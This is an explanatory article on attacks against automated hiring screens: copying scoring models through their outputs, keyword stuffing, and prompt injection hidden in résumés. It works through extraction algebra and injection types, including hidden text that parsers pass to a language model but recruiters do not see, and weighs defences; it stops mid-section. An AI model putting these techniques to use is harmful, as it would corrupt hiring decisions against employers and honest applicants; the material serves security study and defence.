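# Attacks on automated hiring models: model extraction, keyword stuffing and prompt injection, and what penetration tests can show

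## How automated hiring screens work and who might attack them

An automated hiring screen is software that scores, classifies or ranks job applications before a recruiter decides whom to interview. The part that does the scoring, the screening model, usually runs inside an applicant tracking system, the program an employer uses to receive, store and route applications. Older screening models compare words in the résumé with words in the job description. Newer ones use a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, which can process both documents and return a score with a written reason. Applicants can use technical attacks to raise their scores, and competitors may use them to copy the software.

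Estimates of how many employers screen this way differ widely, and most count any kind of "AI". SHRM, a professional body for human resources (HR) staff, surveyed its own research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% of respondents had AI in their HR function and 27% had it in recruiting, with résumé parsing among the routine uses. Large organisations were more likely to have AI in HR, at 60% of those with at least 5,000 employees against 33% of those with fewer than 100. The figures are rough because SHRM did not weight the data and gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another.

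Companies that sell to this market report much higher figures. Resume Genius, which sells a résumé builder, reports that 58% of hiring managers use AI to review résumés and applications. MyPerfectResume, another résumé-builder company, reports in *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* that 73% of 1,000 US hiring managers use AI in hiring decisions. The closest to a figure for language models comes from Hirevue, which sells interviewing and assessment software. Its *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026) reports that 85% of HR departments use generative AI or plan to this year, but this covers all HR work. A figure of roughly 90% of employers also circulates, though *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) repeats it only with the word "allegedly". SHRM's figure is the safest to build on. If 27% of its respondents' organisations used any AI in recruiting, at most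 27% had a language model scoring résumés.

### One résumé through the system

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) built test résumés for a job as a back-end software engineer. The job requires back-end experience, REST APIs (a common way for programs to exchange data over the web), SQL (the standard language for querying databases) and automated testing. The baseline résumé shows those skills and three years of work in the programming language Go.

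The applicant uploads a PDF and fills in a form. The system stores the file and passes it to a parser, which turns it into plain text. A typical parser extracts the text stored in the file, not the text visible on the page, so its output can include words that no reader sees. Every hidden-text attack depends on this difference. The parser then sorts the text into structured fields for employers, job titles, dates, skills and degrees.

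The application form usually contains knock-out questions with fixed answers, such as whether the applicant has a work permit or holds the licence that the job requires. A wrong answer ends the application, whatever the résumé contains.

Scoring comes next, often in more than one pass. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) worked with résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting-software company. They describe systems that first match the structured fields against the job requirements by keyword or rule, even when a language model is used later. They suspect that this order determines which attacks succeed. The parser may drop a planted command before any language model receives it, because the command fits no field, whereas a planted skill goes into the skills field and is passed on with the real ones.

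The system then records the result and shortlists the best applications for the recruiter. Roy and colleagues recommend that the record include the score, the reasons and the screening rules in force, and that it mark any exception an administrator approved. A later reviewer should be able to tell whether the engineer met the SQL requirement or had it waived.

Employers differ in how much a recruiter contributes after the automated screen. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gathered evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* presents the findings, and National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools* reports that employers most commonly automate the early filtering of candidates. The regulator's key finding, quoted by the legal publisher Chambers, is that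 many employers who automate recruitment are "likely relying on solely automated decisions" for part of the process. The employers volunteered, so they are not a representative sample of the country. But where nobody checks the reasons for a score, anyone who can manipulate the score can change the hiring decision.

### Three kinds of scorer

The simplest scorer counts matching keywords. If the job lists four terms and the résumé contains three of them, the score is 3/4. Such a scorer takes little compute and is easy to explain, but it misses anything the applicant phrased differently. A scorer that matches only the exact phrase "automated testing" would give the engineer's résumé no credit for "unit and integration tests", though a recruiter in the field would accept that as automated testing.

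Embedding similarity gets around the wording problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Treat each list as an arrow in a space of many dimensions, j for the job and r for the résumé. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between them:

s = (j · r) / (|j| |r|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products; the denominator removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An employer can rank applicants by this score. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it to simulate a job market with 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job postings. They matched each candidate with the five closest jobs and removed pairs that scored below 0.5, which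 left 699 jobs with at least one plausible applicant.

A language model takes the job description and the résumé as text, along with the employer's instructions, and writes an answer. Mu and colleagues set the task up as a function f(J, R), where J is the job and R the résumé, with three possible outputs: no match (0), potential match (1) and strong match (2). An attack replaces R with an altered résumé R′, and they count it as a success if

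f(J, R′) − f(J, R) > 0

so that the altered version lands at least one level higher than the original for the same job. The language model can recognise that integration tests are automated tests, which is the reason to use one. The flexibility has a price. The employer's instructions and the applicant's résumé reach the model in the same form, as words, and the model has to work out which of those words it should obey.

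### Each résumé alone, in pairs, or all in one prompt

An employer that uses a language model must also decide what to ask it. The prompt, which is all the text the model receives, can contain one résumé, two, or a batch.

When the model screens one résumé at a time, it can return a yes or no, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, or a checklist that marks each qualification as present, absent or unclear. Roy and colleagues tested all four formats on 210 synthetic résumés for 14 jobs, using four openly downloadable models and 20 runs per résumé. They removed required qualifications or added preferred ones and checked whether the answer changed. The 0-to-100 score responded most reliably to these edits, and the yes-or-no answer responded least reliably. With the checklist, every model detected added qualifications, but the detection rate for missing ones ranged from 26% with MiniMax-M3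 to 87% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Scores from different models are not directly comparable. Roy and colleagues looked for the cut-off score that best reproduced each model's yes-or-no decisions and found values between 53 and 73. An employer that changes models but keeps the old cut-off has therefore changed its hiring standard, perhaps without noticing.

In pairwise comparison, the employer asks a model which of two candidates is stronger. For 200 applicants, this takes 19,900 calls, or 39,800 if the employer runs each pair in both orders. Running both orders is close to necessary, because all four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra did so 58% more often. When the stronger résumé came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time.

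The batch method puts several candidates into one prompt and asks for a ranking. Roy and colleagues tested four résumés in all 24 possible orders, and the strongest candidate did best when listed last. Batching needs fewer model calls than scoring résumés one at a time, but text planted in one résumé might also affect how the model treats the other candidates. When résumés are scored separately, planted text can raise only the attacker's own score.

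### What counts as an attack

Model extraction means building a copy of a model, or recovering its internal settings, from its outputs for chosen inputs. For example, an attacker might submit the same invented résumé with two, four and six years of experience and get scores of 50, 60 and 70. Each extra year seems to add five points, and the attacker can start building a copy from that estimate. The copy is called a surrogate, and its fidelity is the share of cases in which its output matches the target model's, including cases where the target is wrong. The number of queries needed for extraction depends heavily on the type of model.

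Keyword stuffing means adding job-relevant terms to a résumé to raise its match score. The terms can be visible, as when an applicant puts "teamwork" in every line of her employment history, or hidden in the file so that only the parser detects them.

Prompt injection is text in a document that is meant to steer the language model reading it. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) explains why it can work by dividing the prompt into a region for the employer's instructions and a region for the candidate's material. An injection can work only if some of the candidate's text ends up in the instruction region. In a carelessly built system this happens by default, because the software pastes the résumé after the instructions without marking the boundary. Mu and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get forbidden content out of a model. A successful résumé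 injection produces an ordinary assessment that is wrong.

Prompt injection takes several forms, and the experiments give different results for them:

- Instruction injection gives the model an order. A harmless example is a line in a résumé that tells the software to mention pineapples in its summary. If pineapples turn up, the model has obeyed the candidate.
- Descriptive injection praises the candidate without giving an order or adding a qualification, for instance a sentence calling her a delight to work with.
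- Data injection puts skills, experience or job requirements where a parser extracts them and a human reader does not see them. The word "spreadsheets" in an invisible line, which the parser then copies into the skills field, would be one.

The classes of attack overlap, since a hidden list of skills is both keyword stuffing and data injection. Researchers also classify attacks differently. Mu and colleagues treat invisible keywords and fabricated experience as separate attacks, while Zhang and colleagues, who found hidden injections in about 1% of real résumés, count both as data injection.

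A technical attack exploits some difference between the way software handles a document and the way a person does. The attack can be in plain view. Barach's benchmark includes an order to the model in an ordinary visible note, which a recruiter would ignore or treat as a reason to reject the applicant, but which a language model might follow. A false claim about qualifications is a different problem. If the engineer writes that she has ten years of experience when she has three, the software and the recruiter both read the same claim, and either may believe it. Barach leaves such claims out of his threat model as a problem of truthfulness. The remedy is a reference check or a practical test.

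### Who attacks, and with what access

A threat model is a description of who attacks, what they want, and what they can see, send and change. The same screening product faces several kinds of attacker, and an attack that is easy for one can be impossible for another.

| Actor | Goal | Access | Number of queries | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single applicant | An interview | Full control of her own résumé file and form answers; no view of the system | Usually one per vacancy | One late yes or no, or silence |
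| Coaching service | Advice that gets clients interviews, and a surrogate to test it on | Many clients' résumés and the results they report | As many as its clients' applications | Many late yes-or-no answers, for different people and jobs |
| Rival with a customer account | A competing product without the development cost | The same interface as any paying employer; free choice of résumés and job descriptions | Large, up to the limits of price and usage caps | Scores or rankings in bulk, perhaps with reasons |
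| Insider at the employer or vendor | To push through or block a candidate, or to take the model | Requests to the screening model; for some staff also the rules, records or model files | As many as the job allows, usually under the person's own login | Scores and reasons; for some staff the model itself |
| Outside intruder | Applicants' data, the model, or power over results | None at first; afterwards whatever the break-in opens | None at first; then those of the stolen account | Nothing at first; possibly everything later |
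| Auditor who copies the model | To look for bias and error | By agreement, or through an ordinary account | A number fixed by contract or budget | Scores, sometimes with documentation |

Security researchers classify attacks by the attacker's level of access. A white-box attacker has the whole model, a black-box attacker can only send queries and read the answers, and a no-box attacker cannot even query the model. Zhang and colleagues treat the applicant as a no-box attacker. She can change her PDF however she likes, and she knows in general terms that employers use automated screening. She does not know the prompt, the parser or the model, and she cannot test anything on the real system beforehand.

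A customer with an API key can learn much more about a screening model than an applicant can. (An API is a connection through which one program sends requests to another, and the key is the password for it.) In tests by Roy and colleagues, MiniMax-M3 gave a back-end engineer's baseline résumé an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed and rose to 81.2 when three preferred qualifications were added. When the researchers asked the same model for a yes or no, it shortlisted every version every time. A customer who sees the scores can therefore learn what the model rewards from three résumés, but an applicant who sees only these decisions can't.

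An applicant is in an even worse position. Her answer may arrive weeks later, after a recruiter has read the file and other candidates have entered the pool, and she cannot send the unaltered résumé to the same vacancy for comparison. If she added some text and got an interview, she does not know whether the text helped. A coaching service can pool many such results and look for patterns, but its data are poor because clients and jobs differ, and people who got an interview are probably more willing to report back.

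Insiders pose a separate problem because the same request can be legitimate or not depending on who makes it. Roy and colleagues tested three such requests: to waive a requirement, to shortlist a candidate regardless of qualifications, and to reject a candidate who meets every requirement. An authorised administrator may have a good reason to waive a requirement, but an ordinary recruiter who asks for the same thing is exceeding her permissions. A system that refused all such requests would stop the recruiter but also block every legitimate exception.

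An auditor can use the same technique as a rival, differing only in purpose and permission. With a surrogate model, the auditor can change names or dates on thousands of invented résumés without sending them to the live service. It then matters more that the surrogate reproduces the target's decisions than that it makes good ones, because a surrogate that corrected the target's mistakes would hide what the auditor is looking for.

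An applicant who plants text in a résumé cannot stay anonymous, as attackers can in most prompt injection, where the text is on a web page or in a message. Her name, telephone number and employment history have to be real for her to receive an interview invitation. The employer keeps the file, so if the planted text is discovered, even years later, the résumé is evidence of the attempt and identifies the person who benefits from it. This evidence is not conclusive, because design templates and file converters also leave invisible text behind, as Zhang and colleagues found when they checked their detector's false alarms by hand.

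Because a person may also open the file, Barach concludes that hidden text must meet two conditions. It must survive extraction so that the model receives it, and it must stay out of sight on the page. The second condition is harder to meet when the attack succeeds, because a recruiter is most likely to read the résumés ranked highest. If the recruiter's screen shows the parsed text instead of the original page, the hidden words are visible. A rival's test résumés don't carry this risk, since they describe people who do not exist and can be traced only to the customer account.

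## Copying a scoring model through its answers

A rival with a customer account can copy a simple scoring model exactly, sometimes with only a few dozen test résumés. The calculation is ordinary algebra. It works on logistic regression, a common type of model that adds up weighted features of an application and converts the total into a probability. Suppose the model uses d features, such as years of experience or the number of required skills. Write x for the list of an applicant's feature values, w for the list of weights, and β for the intercept, a constant that the model adds to every total. The score is

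p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + β))

Taking the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), undoes the curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + β

The attacker knows x because she wrote the test résumé, and she knows p because the service returned it. Each score therefore gives her one linear equation whose unknowns are the d weights and the intercept. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that d + 1 exact scores are necessary and sufficient to solve for these unknowns, as long as none of the equations follows from the others.

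Take a scorer with two features, years of experience and number of required skills. The attacker submits three invented résumés:

| Test résumé | Returned score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| No experience, no required skills | 0.0474 | −3.0 |
| One year, no required skills | 0.0759 | −2.5 |
| No experience, one required skill | 0.1192 | −2.0 |

The first row gives the intercept, −3. Each year of experience adds 0.5 to the log-odds and each skill adds 1, so those are the two weights. The attacker can now calculate any applicant's score without submitting the résumé. For an applicant with four years of experience and two skills, the log-odds are −3 + 2 + 2 = 1, which converts to a score of 0.73.

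She does need to know what form the equations take. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model theft, lists the model's architecture among the requirements of this attack. If she is unsure, she can fit several candidates to the same set of answers and keep the one that correctly predicts the other answers. A hiring service adds another obstacle because the customer submits a document and the vendor's software selects which features to extract from it. Tramèr's team overcame a mild version of this on Amazon's machine-learning service, which sorted numbers into bins before scoring them. They found the edges of the bins by searching each feature's range for points where the output jumped. They did not test services that count words in a text, although they expected that method of extracting features to be easy to work out too.

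### Yes-or-no answers and the minimum number of queries

Hiding the scores slows this attack but doesn't stop it. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, showed how to recover a linear model, such as a spam filter, from yes-or-no answers. Suppose the employer in the example shortlists everyone who scores above 0.5, which means log-odds above zero. The attacker starts with one résumé that passes and one that fails, and changes the first into the second one feature at a time until the decision flips. The last feature she changed must affect the score. If that feature is years of experience, she finds the cut-off by repeatedly halving the range. For a candidate with no required skills, the cut-off is six years, and she can locate it to within three months using six answers, starting from a range of 0 to 16 years. She then adds one required skill and repeats the search. The cut-off drops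 to four years, so a skill is worth two years of experience.

She can't work out the probabilities from yes-or-no answers, because doubling both weights and the intercept would change the scores without changing any decision. The answers reveal only the ratios between weights, which are enough for someone who just wants an interview.

Tramèr and colleagues compared how many queries three methods needed to copy a set of logistic models with two outcomes. Solving equations took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Lowd and Meek's method took about 2,050 on average, roughly 50 times as many. In the third method, adaptive retraining, the attacker trains a rough copy on a few of the target's answers, submits the cases that the copy scores closest to the cutoff between the two outcomes, and trains again. This took 827 queries on average and produced copies that gave the same answer as the target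 on over 99% of tested inputs.

Line search doesn't work on keywords, because it needs a feature that can change by small amounts and a keyword is either in the résumé or not. For features of this kind, Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given word can ever change the result is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A word with a small weight changes the result only when the weights of the other words add up to almost exactly the cut-off. Finding such a combination is subset sum, a standard hard problem.

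But an attacker doesn't need the full set of weights. Lowd and Meek also gave a method for disguising a message with at most twice the minimum number of word changes. It starts from a message that passes the filter and keeps undoing changes, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the message still passes. They tested it on two spam filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With 1,000 common words to choose from, the median successful run took about 25,000 queries and 34 word changes against one filter, and 10,000 queries and 12 changes against the other. Some runs failed at the start because the method never found a word that changed the result. An applicant can hardly submit 25,000 applications to test a hiring model, as a spammer can by sending test messages to himself.

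A counting argument sets a minimum number of answers for any method of this sort. If a model has 50 parameters and the vendor stores each one in 8 bits, the parameters occupy 400 bits, so there are 2^400 possible models. After n yes-or-no answers, the attacker's record of them is one of at most 2^n possibilities. If n is below 400, there are fewer possible records than models, so at least two models would produce the same record and she could not tell them apart. She therefore needs at least 400 yes-or-no answers to be sure of identifying any such model. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values and carries at most log₂ 101 ≈ 6.66 bits, so she would need at least 400/6.66 scores, which rounds up to 61.

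Real attacks usually need many more answers, because most answers carry less than the maximum information. If the model rejects 95% of test résumés, a yes-or-no answer carries only 0.29 bits on average, so 400 bits would take about 1,400 answers. Line search and adaptive retraining need fewer because they pick résumés close to the cut-off, where either answer is about equally likely. An attacker can also stop earlier if she already has a good idea of the weights or will accept an approximate copy. She can get only an approximate copy of a language model this way, because an exact copy of a model with a billion parameters at 8 bits each would take at least 1.2 billion scores on the 0–100 scale.

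### What counts as a good copy

In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) sort attacks by how closely the copy has to match the target. Exact recovery means obtaining the target's own parameters. For many neural networks this is impossible from answers alone, because different parameters can produce identical behaviour. In a common design, for example, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it changes no output. The most an attacker can then achieve is functional equivalence, where the copy and the target agree on every possible input. Fidelity requires agreement only over a stated population of inputs, such as the applicants for nursing jobs. Task accuracy requires the copy to give correct answers, whether or not they match the target's.

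A rival who wants a product to sell cares about task accuracy and would prefer a copy without the target's mistakes. An applicant who wants to test changes to her résumé needs fidelity, meaning that the copy gives the same scores as the target even where the target is wrong.

Even functional equivalence can be impractical to achieve. Jagielski and colleagues proved that copying some small networks requires a number of queries that grows exponentially with the network's width, because a network can behave differently on a tiny fraction of inputs. For example, a screening model with 20 yes-or-no features might reject one particular combination of answers for no visible reason. An attacker with no hint may have to try nearly all 1,048,576 combinations before she finds it, and until then her copy would seem to match the model perfectly.

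Fidelity is the usual measure, but it can mislead when most applicants fail. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the target passes 50 of them. A copy that rejects everyone agrees with the target on 950 applicants, so its fidelity is 95%, though it reproduces none of the target's criteria. A second copy that finds 40 of the 50 and wrongly passes 30 others makes 40 errors, so its fidelity is 96%. The difference between the copies is clear when the tester reports agreement separately for applicants the target passed and those it rejected. Among those it passed, the first copy agrees on none and the second on 80%.

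The choice of test inputs matters just as much. Jagielski and colleagues trained several copies of an image classifier for clothing on the same data, changing only the random elements of training. The copies agreed on about 93.4% of ordinary test images. The researchers add that much of this agreement was to be expected, because the models were right about 90% of the time. Agreement fell to 67% on images altered to cause errors and to 60% on random inputs. An attacker who pads a résumé with unusual text is moving away from the ordinary cases, where the copy is most reliable.

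### What researchers have copied

In early experiments on commercial services, Tramèr and colleagues trained models on Amazon and BigML, which hosted machine-learning models for customers, and then copied them through the public interface. One of the Amazon models predicted income from census-type data, with features much like those on a job application form. Copying it took 1,485 queries, 149 seconds and $0.15, and the copy agreed with the original on every tested input.

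BigML used decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions, much as knock-out questions do. Equation-solving does not work on a tree, so the researchers used the confidence value in each answer to identify the branch that had produced it. They changed one feature at a time, and a new confidence value meant that the case had moved to another branch. In both tests, the researchers owned the targets and knew a good deal about their design, so the results show what the interfaces revealed but not how well an outsider would do against a vendor that hides its features.

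An attacker needs fewer queries if she already has many unlabelled examples. Jagielski and colleagues copied a 97.4% accurate classifier for photographs of house numbers. A copy trained only on the target's answers to 250 images was 79.3% accurate. When the copy also learned from the remaining images, with no further queries to the target, its accuracy rose to 95.8%. A coaching service with thousands of clients' résumés has enough unlabelled examples to do the same, but it would have trouble getting reliable answers for even 250 of them.

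#### Explanations

Employers and regulators often want a reason with each score, but reasons can help an attacker copy the model faster than scores do. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. For a plain linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so a single explanation reveals all of them. For a model that recognises handwritten digits, the researchers needed 10 gradients to build a copy with 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 ordinary predictions. Copying larger image models took about a tenth as many gradients as predictions.

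A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the decision, such as two more years of experience. It gives the attacker a point just across the cut-off, which she would otherwise have to find by line search. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) tested this on data about income, criminal records and credit defaults. The copies reached higher fidelity than those from an ordinary attack that used 8,059 queries on the income data and 4,948 on the credit data. An attacker who knew only how common each feature value was did better than an ordinary attacker with eight times as many answers and full knowledge of the data.

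Most hiring tools that use a language model return a written reason or a checklist, which adds information even though it is not a gradient. A checklist of eight requirements, each marked present, absent or unclear, can carry up to 12.7 bits, nearly twice as much as a score from 0 to 100. A written reason that gives the points for each requirement would nearly reveal the weights, but only if it reflects how the model reached its score. A language model can write a plausible reason that does not.

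#### Language models

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that recovered the last layer of models OpenAI was selling at the time. A language model reduces the text so far to a list of h numbers. Its last layer multiplies that list by a fixed matrix to produce a score for every token, or word fragment, in a vocabulary of far more than h tokens. With two numbers and five tokens, each answer would be a list of five scores that mixes the same two columns of the matrix, so a third answer would add nothing new to the first two. The researchers collected answers until new ones were mixtures of earlier ones, and the count at that point gave them h. The same answers gave them the matrix, up to a transformation that they could not determine.

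The attack needed an interface that returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower a token's score. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. The attack would not work on a hiring tool that returns only a score and a paragraph. The researchers saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it.

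The comparison below covers the main extraction results with a known number of queries. The results do not form a ranking, because the attackers had different access and goals. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that use explanations, gives the same warning about its own comparison.

| Study | Target | Answers received | Queries | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | Income model on Amazon | Probabilities | 1,485 | $0.15 | Agreed on all tested inputs |
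| Tramèr and colleagues | Credit decision tree on BigML | Labels and confidence values | 1,150 | Owner sets the price | Exact description of the tree |
| Milli and colleagues | Digit classifier, run by the researchers | Gradients | 10 | None | 95% accuracy |
| Carlini and colleagues | OpenAI's ada, last layer | Token probabilities | Under 20 million | $4 | Nearly identical weights |
| Carlini and colleagues | OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, value of h only | Token probabilities | Under 40 million | $800 | Correct value, which OpenAI confirmed |

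A rival can profit from a language model without recovering its parameters, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or some 670 per account. Fortune (2026) reported these claims as allegations, and Anthropic competes with the accused companies. Even if the figures are right, they do not measure how closely the resulting models match Claude.

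#### Ranked lists and hiring models

Some employers see only an ordered list of candidates. That is enough to train a surrogate. *PRADA* (2022) describes the procedure for search engines, where a query plays the part of the job description and documents play the part of résumés. The attacker submits many queries, treats the top k documents in each returned list as relevant and the others as irrelevant, and trains a model of her own to reproduce the split. The training minimises

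L = max(0, m − s(top) + s(rest))

where s is the surrogate's score and m is a margin by which the top documents should win. If the margin is 0.3 and the surrogate gives a top document 0.7 and a lower one 0.6, the loss is 0.2, and training pushes the two scores apart until it reaches zero. *Order-Disorder* (2022) builds its surrogate from pairs of higher and lower documents in the same lists, and *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2023) describes an earlier attack that copied a recommender from its top-k lists alone.

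The attacker had an advantage in these experiments. In *PRADA*, the target and the surrogate both started from BERT, an openly available language model, so the copy began with much of what the target contained. An attacker could easily have the same advantage in hiring, since a vendor that builds on a public model has only its additional training, instructions and cut-offs to protect. Embedding models that vendors rent from a large provider can't be assumed safe either. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) is about stealing commercial embedding models.

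No one appears to have published an extraction of a hiring model that an employer was using. *Attacks against Ranking Algorithms with Text Embeddings* (2021) is the closest work, and describes attacks on two recruitment algorithms in the researchers' own test set-up. One algorithm accepted or rejected each résumé, and the other ranked résumés by the similarity of their embeddings to the job description. The attacker could submit a résumé repeatedly and see the result each time, while all the other résumés in the pool stayed the same. The researchers used the results to train a neural network to predict which keywords would help a given résumé. This network is a surrogate only for the effect of edits and does not reproduce the scores.

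The lack of published cases is only weak evidence that hiring models are hard to copy. Rivals who copy a model have no reason to publish, and vendors' terms may deter researchers from trying. General results on model extraction make it likely that a paying customer could copy a small scorer that returns precise numbers. It is much less certain that a customer could copy a language-model screener, because its score may vary between runs and the reasons it gives may not match its scores.

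### Trying out résumé changes on a surrogate

With a surrogate, an attacker can test a thousand versions of a résumé on her own computer and send the employer only the best one. Security researchers say an edit "transfers" if it has the same effect on the employer's model as on the surrogate.

An inexact copy can still be good enough to find edits that work on the target. In the two-feature example, suppose the service had rounded its scores to 0.05, 0.08 and 0.12. The attacker would then calculate slightly wrong values: an intercept of −2.94 and weights of 0.50 and 0.95. An applicant with three years and one skill has true log-odds of −0.5 and fails, and the surrogate gives −0.49. If she adds a second skill, the true value becomes 0.5 and the surrogate's becomes 0.47, so both predict that she passes. The edit transfers because it moves her past the cut-off by much more than the surrogate's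 error. An edit that barely passed on the surrogate could easily fail on the target.

Studies in other fields also found that an inexact copy of a model can be enough to attack it. Tramèr and colleagues cite a parallel study of image classifiers in which copies agreed with the target about 80% of the time, and deceptive images made using those copies usually fooled the target too. In *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2024), edits developed on a surrogate model remained competitive with edits developed on the target itself. This held even when the target, which was built on a language model, ranked documents 4.4% better than the surrogate.

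Transfer is less certain when the surrogate was trained on different data from the target's. The same researchers trained one surrogate on queries from the target's own dataset and another on queries from a different dataset. The second scored 25.7% lower on mean reciprocal rank, a measure that gives 1 if the first relevant document is ranked first, 1/2 if it is ranked second, and so on. A coaching service that learned how a screener scores nursing applications should expect a similar loss when it advises software engineers, and probably a larger one if the vendor uses separate rules for each job.

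A surrogate also goes out of date when its target changes. *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2023) simulates a search engine whose documents and rankings change over time, and retrains the surrogate on fresh answers after each change. A rival with an account can do this, but an applicant who bought a tool trained on last year's results has no sign of a change except repeated rejections.

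The more versions the attacker tries, the more likely it is that the best one scored well because the surrogate overrates it. She can guard against this by training several surrogates with different random settings and keeping only the edits that raise the score on all of them. The text must still get through the employer's parser, which the surrogate may not include. If the employer ranks applicants against each other, the result also depends on who else applied, and no surrogate contains that information.

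### Limits on queries, rounding and monitoring

A vendor can make extraction harder by revealing less, most simply by rounding the scores. Tramèr and colleagues reran their attacks with rounded probabilities. Rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to equation-solving attacks. Rounding to two or three weakened them, but they still worked far better than an attack that used only the final labels. With decision trees, rounding to three or four places badly damaged the attack on most of the trees that sorted cases into classes, but did nothing to protect trees that predicted a number, because each branch still had its own output.

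A score from 0 to 100 is already a probability rounded to two decimal places, so many hiring tools have this protection without having planned it, and customers lose little from the rounding. If a tool returns only grades or a yes or no, an attacker needs perhaps 50 to 100 times as many queries, judging by the simple models that Tramèr's team tested, but the employer can no longer rank the shortlist. When Roy and colleagues compared formats, yes-or-no answers responded least to real differences in qualifications, so an employer who adopts them for security gets a less accurate screen.

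Carlini and colleagues note that adding enough random noise to the model's answers would defeat their attack but could also make the model less useful. In hiring, noise would give identical applicants different scores, and some would lose an interview by chance. If an attacker can repeat a query, averaging 100 answers with independent noise cuts the random error to a tenth.

Rate limits work against attacks that need millions of queries, but not against those that need only dozens. In Tramèr's tests, 41 queries were enough to copy the average logistic model. An employer with 200 applicants must be able to submit 200 résumés, so a limit low enough to stop this attack would also block the employer. Vendors can be stricter about what a query may contain. In 2016, several services accepted cases with most of the features missing, which let an attacker isolate one weight at a time. A hiring vendor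 could refuse nearly empty résumés, but might then turn away school leavers who have little to put in them.

An attacker can also get around a per-customer limit by opening more accounts, as the accounts Anthropic described show. To catch this, the vendor has to combine the query records of all its customers and look for patterns across them. Carlini and colleagues point out that pooling the records creates a serious privacy risk. In hiring, the pool would hold the personal details of everyone who had applied to any of the vendor's customers, and those employers may have no right to let the vendor use the details in this way.

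Monitoring software can look for suspicious patterns instead of counting queries. Long runs of résumés that differ in a single detail are the obvious sign of equation-solving or line search. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers have often got around detectors of this kind, and an attacker could mix her tests with ordinary applications, though she would need more queries. The detector would also flag legitimate users whose queries look like an attempt to copy the model. An auditor who checks for bias sends the same résumé under different names, and a careful employer might change one qualification at a time to find out whether the product works.

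A vendor could deal with this by registering auditors and giving them a separate account with precise scores and no cap on queries. This works for audits the vendor has agreed to, but an outside investigator who suspects the vendor of discrimination would have to identify herself first, and could not be sure that the registered account used the same model that scores applicants. If she used an ordinary account that answered only yes or no, a small bias in scores would change the answer only for candidates near the cut-off, so she would need many more test résumés to measure it.

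## The most that added text can change: limits from theory

Even an applicant who knows exactly what a screening model rewards can gain only so much by adding text. Some limits come from the scoring formula and others from the ranking, since only one résumé can be first.

### Repeating keywords

BM25 is a formula that search engines have long used to rank documents, and a keyword scorer can use it to match résumés to a job description. For each term in the job description it adds

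w × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + bL))

Here f is the number of times the résumé uses the term, w is the term's weight, and L is the résumé's length divided by the average length. The constant k₁ controls how quickly the gain from each further repetition shrinks, and the constant b controls how much extra length lowers the score.

For a résumé of average length, L is 1 and the denominator is f + k₁. With k₁ = 1.2, a common setting, one use of a term scores 1.0w, two uses score 1.38w and ten score 1.96w. The nine extra uses therefore add 0.96w, slightly less than the 1.0w gained by using a missing term of the same weight once. The score for a term stays below 2.2w however often it is repeated. Padding also lowers the scores of other terms. With b = 0.75, doubling the length of an average résumé cuts the score for each term used once from 1.0w to 0.71w.

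Adding a missing term can raise the score far more than this, because BM25 gives rare terms more weight. The usual weight is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)), where n of the N documents contain the term. Suppose 150 of 200 résumés mention SQL and 10 mention a particular payroll program. The weights are then 0.29 for SQL and 2.95 for the program. One mention of the program adds 2.95, while repeating "SQL" endlessly can't raise that term's total above 0.64.

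A stuffed résumé can still outscore an honest one despite this cap. If a job lists four terms of equal weight, a résumé that uses each once scores 4.0, but one that uses only three of them, ten times each, scores 5.9. A scorer that checks only whether each term is present would rank the honest résumé first. But both that scorer and BM25 would give full credit for a listed skill that the applicant doesn't have.

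### Places in a ranking

No formula of this kind is known for language models, but in a ranking, no attack can raise a résumé at place r by more than r − 1 places.

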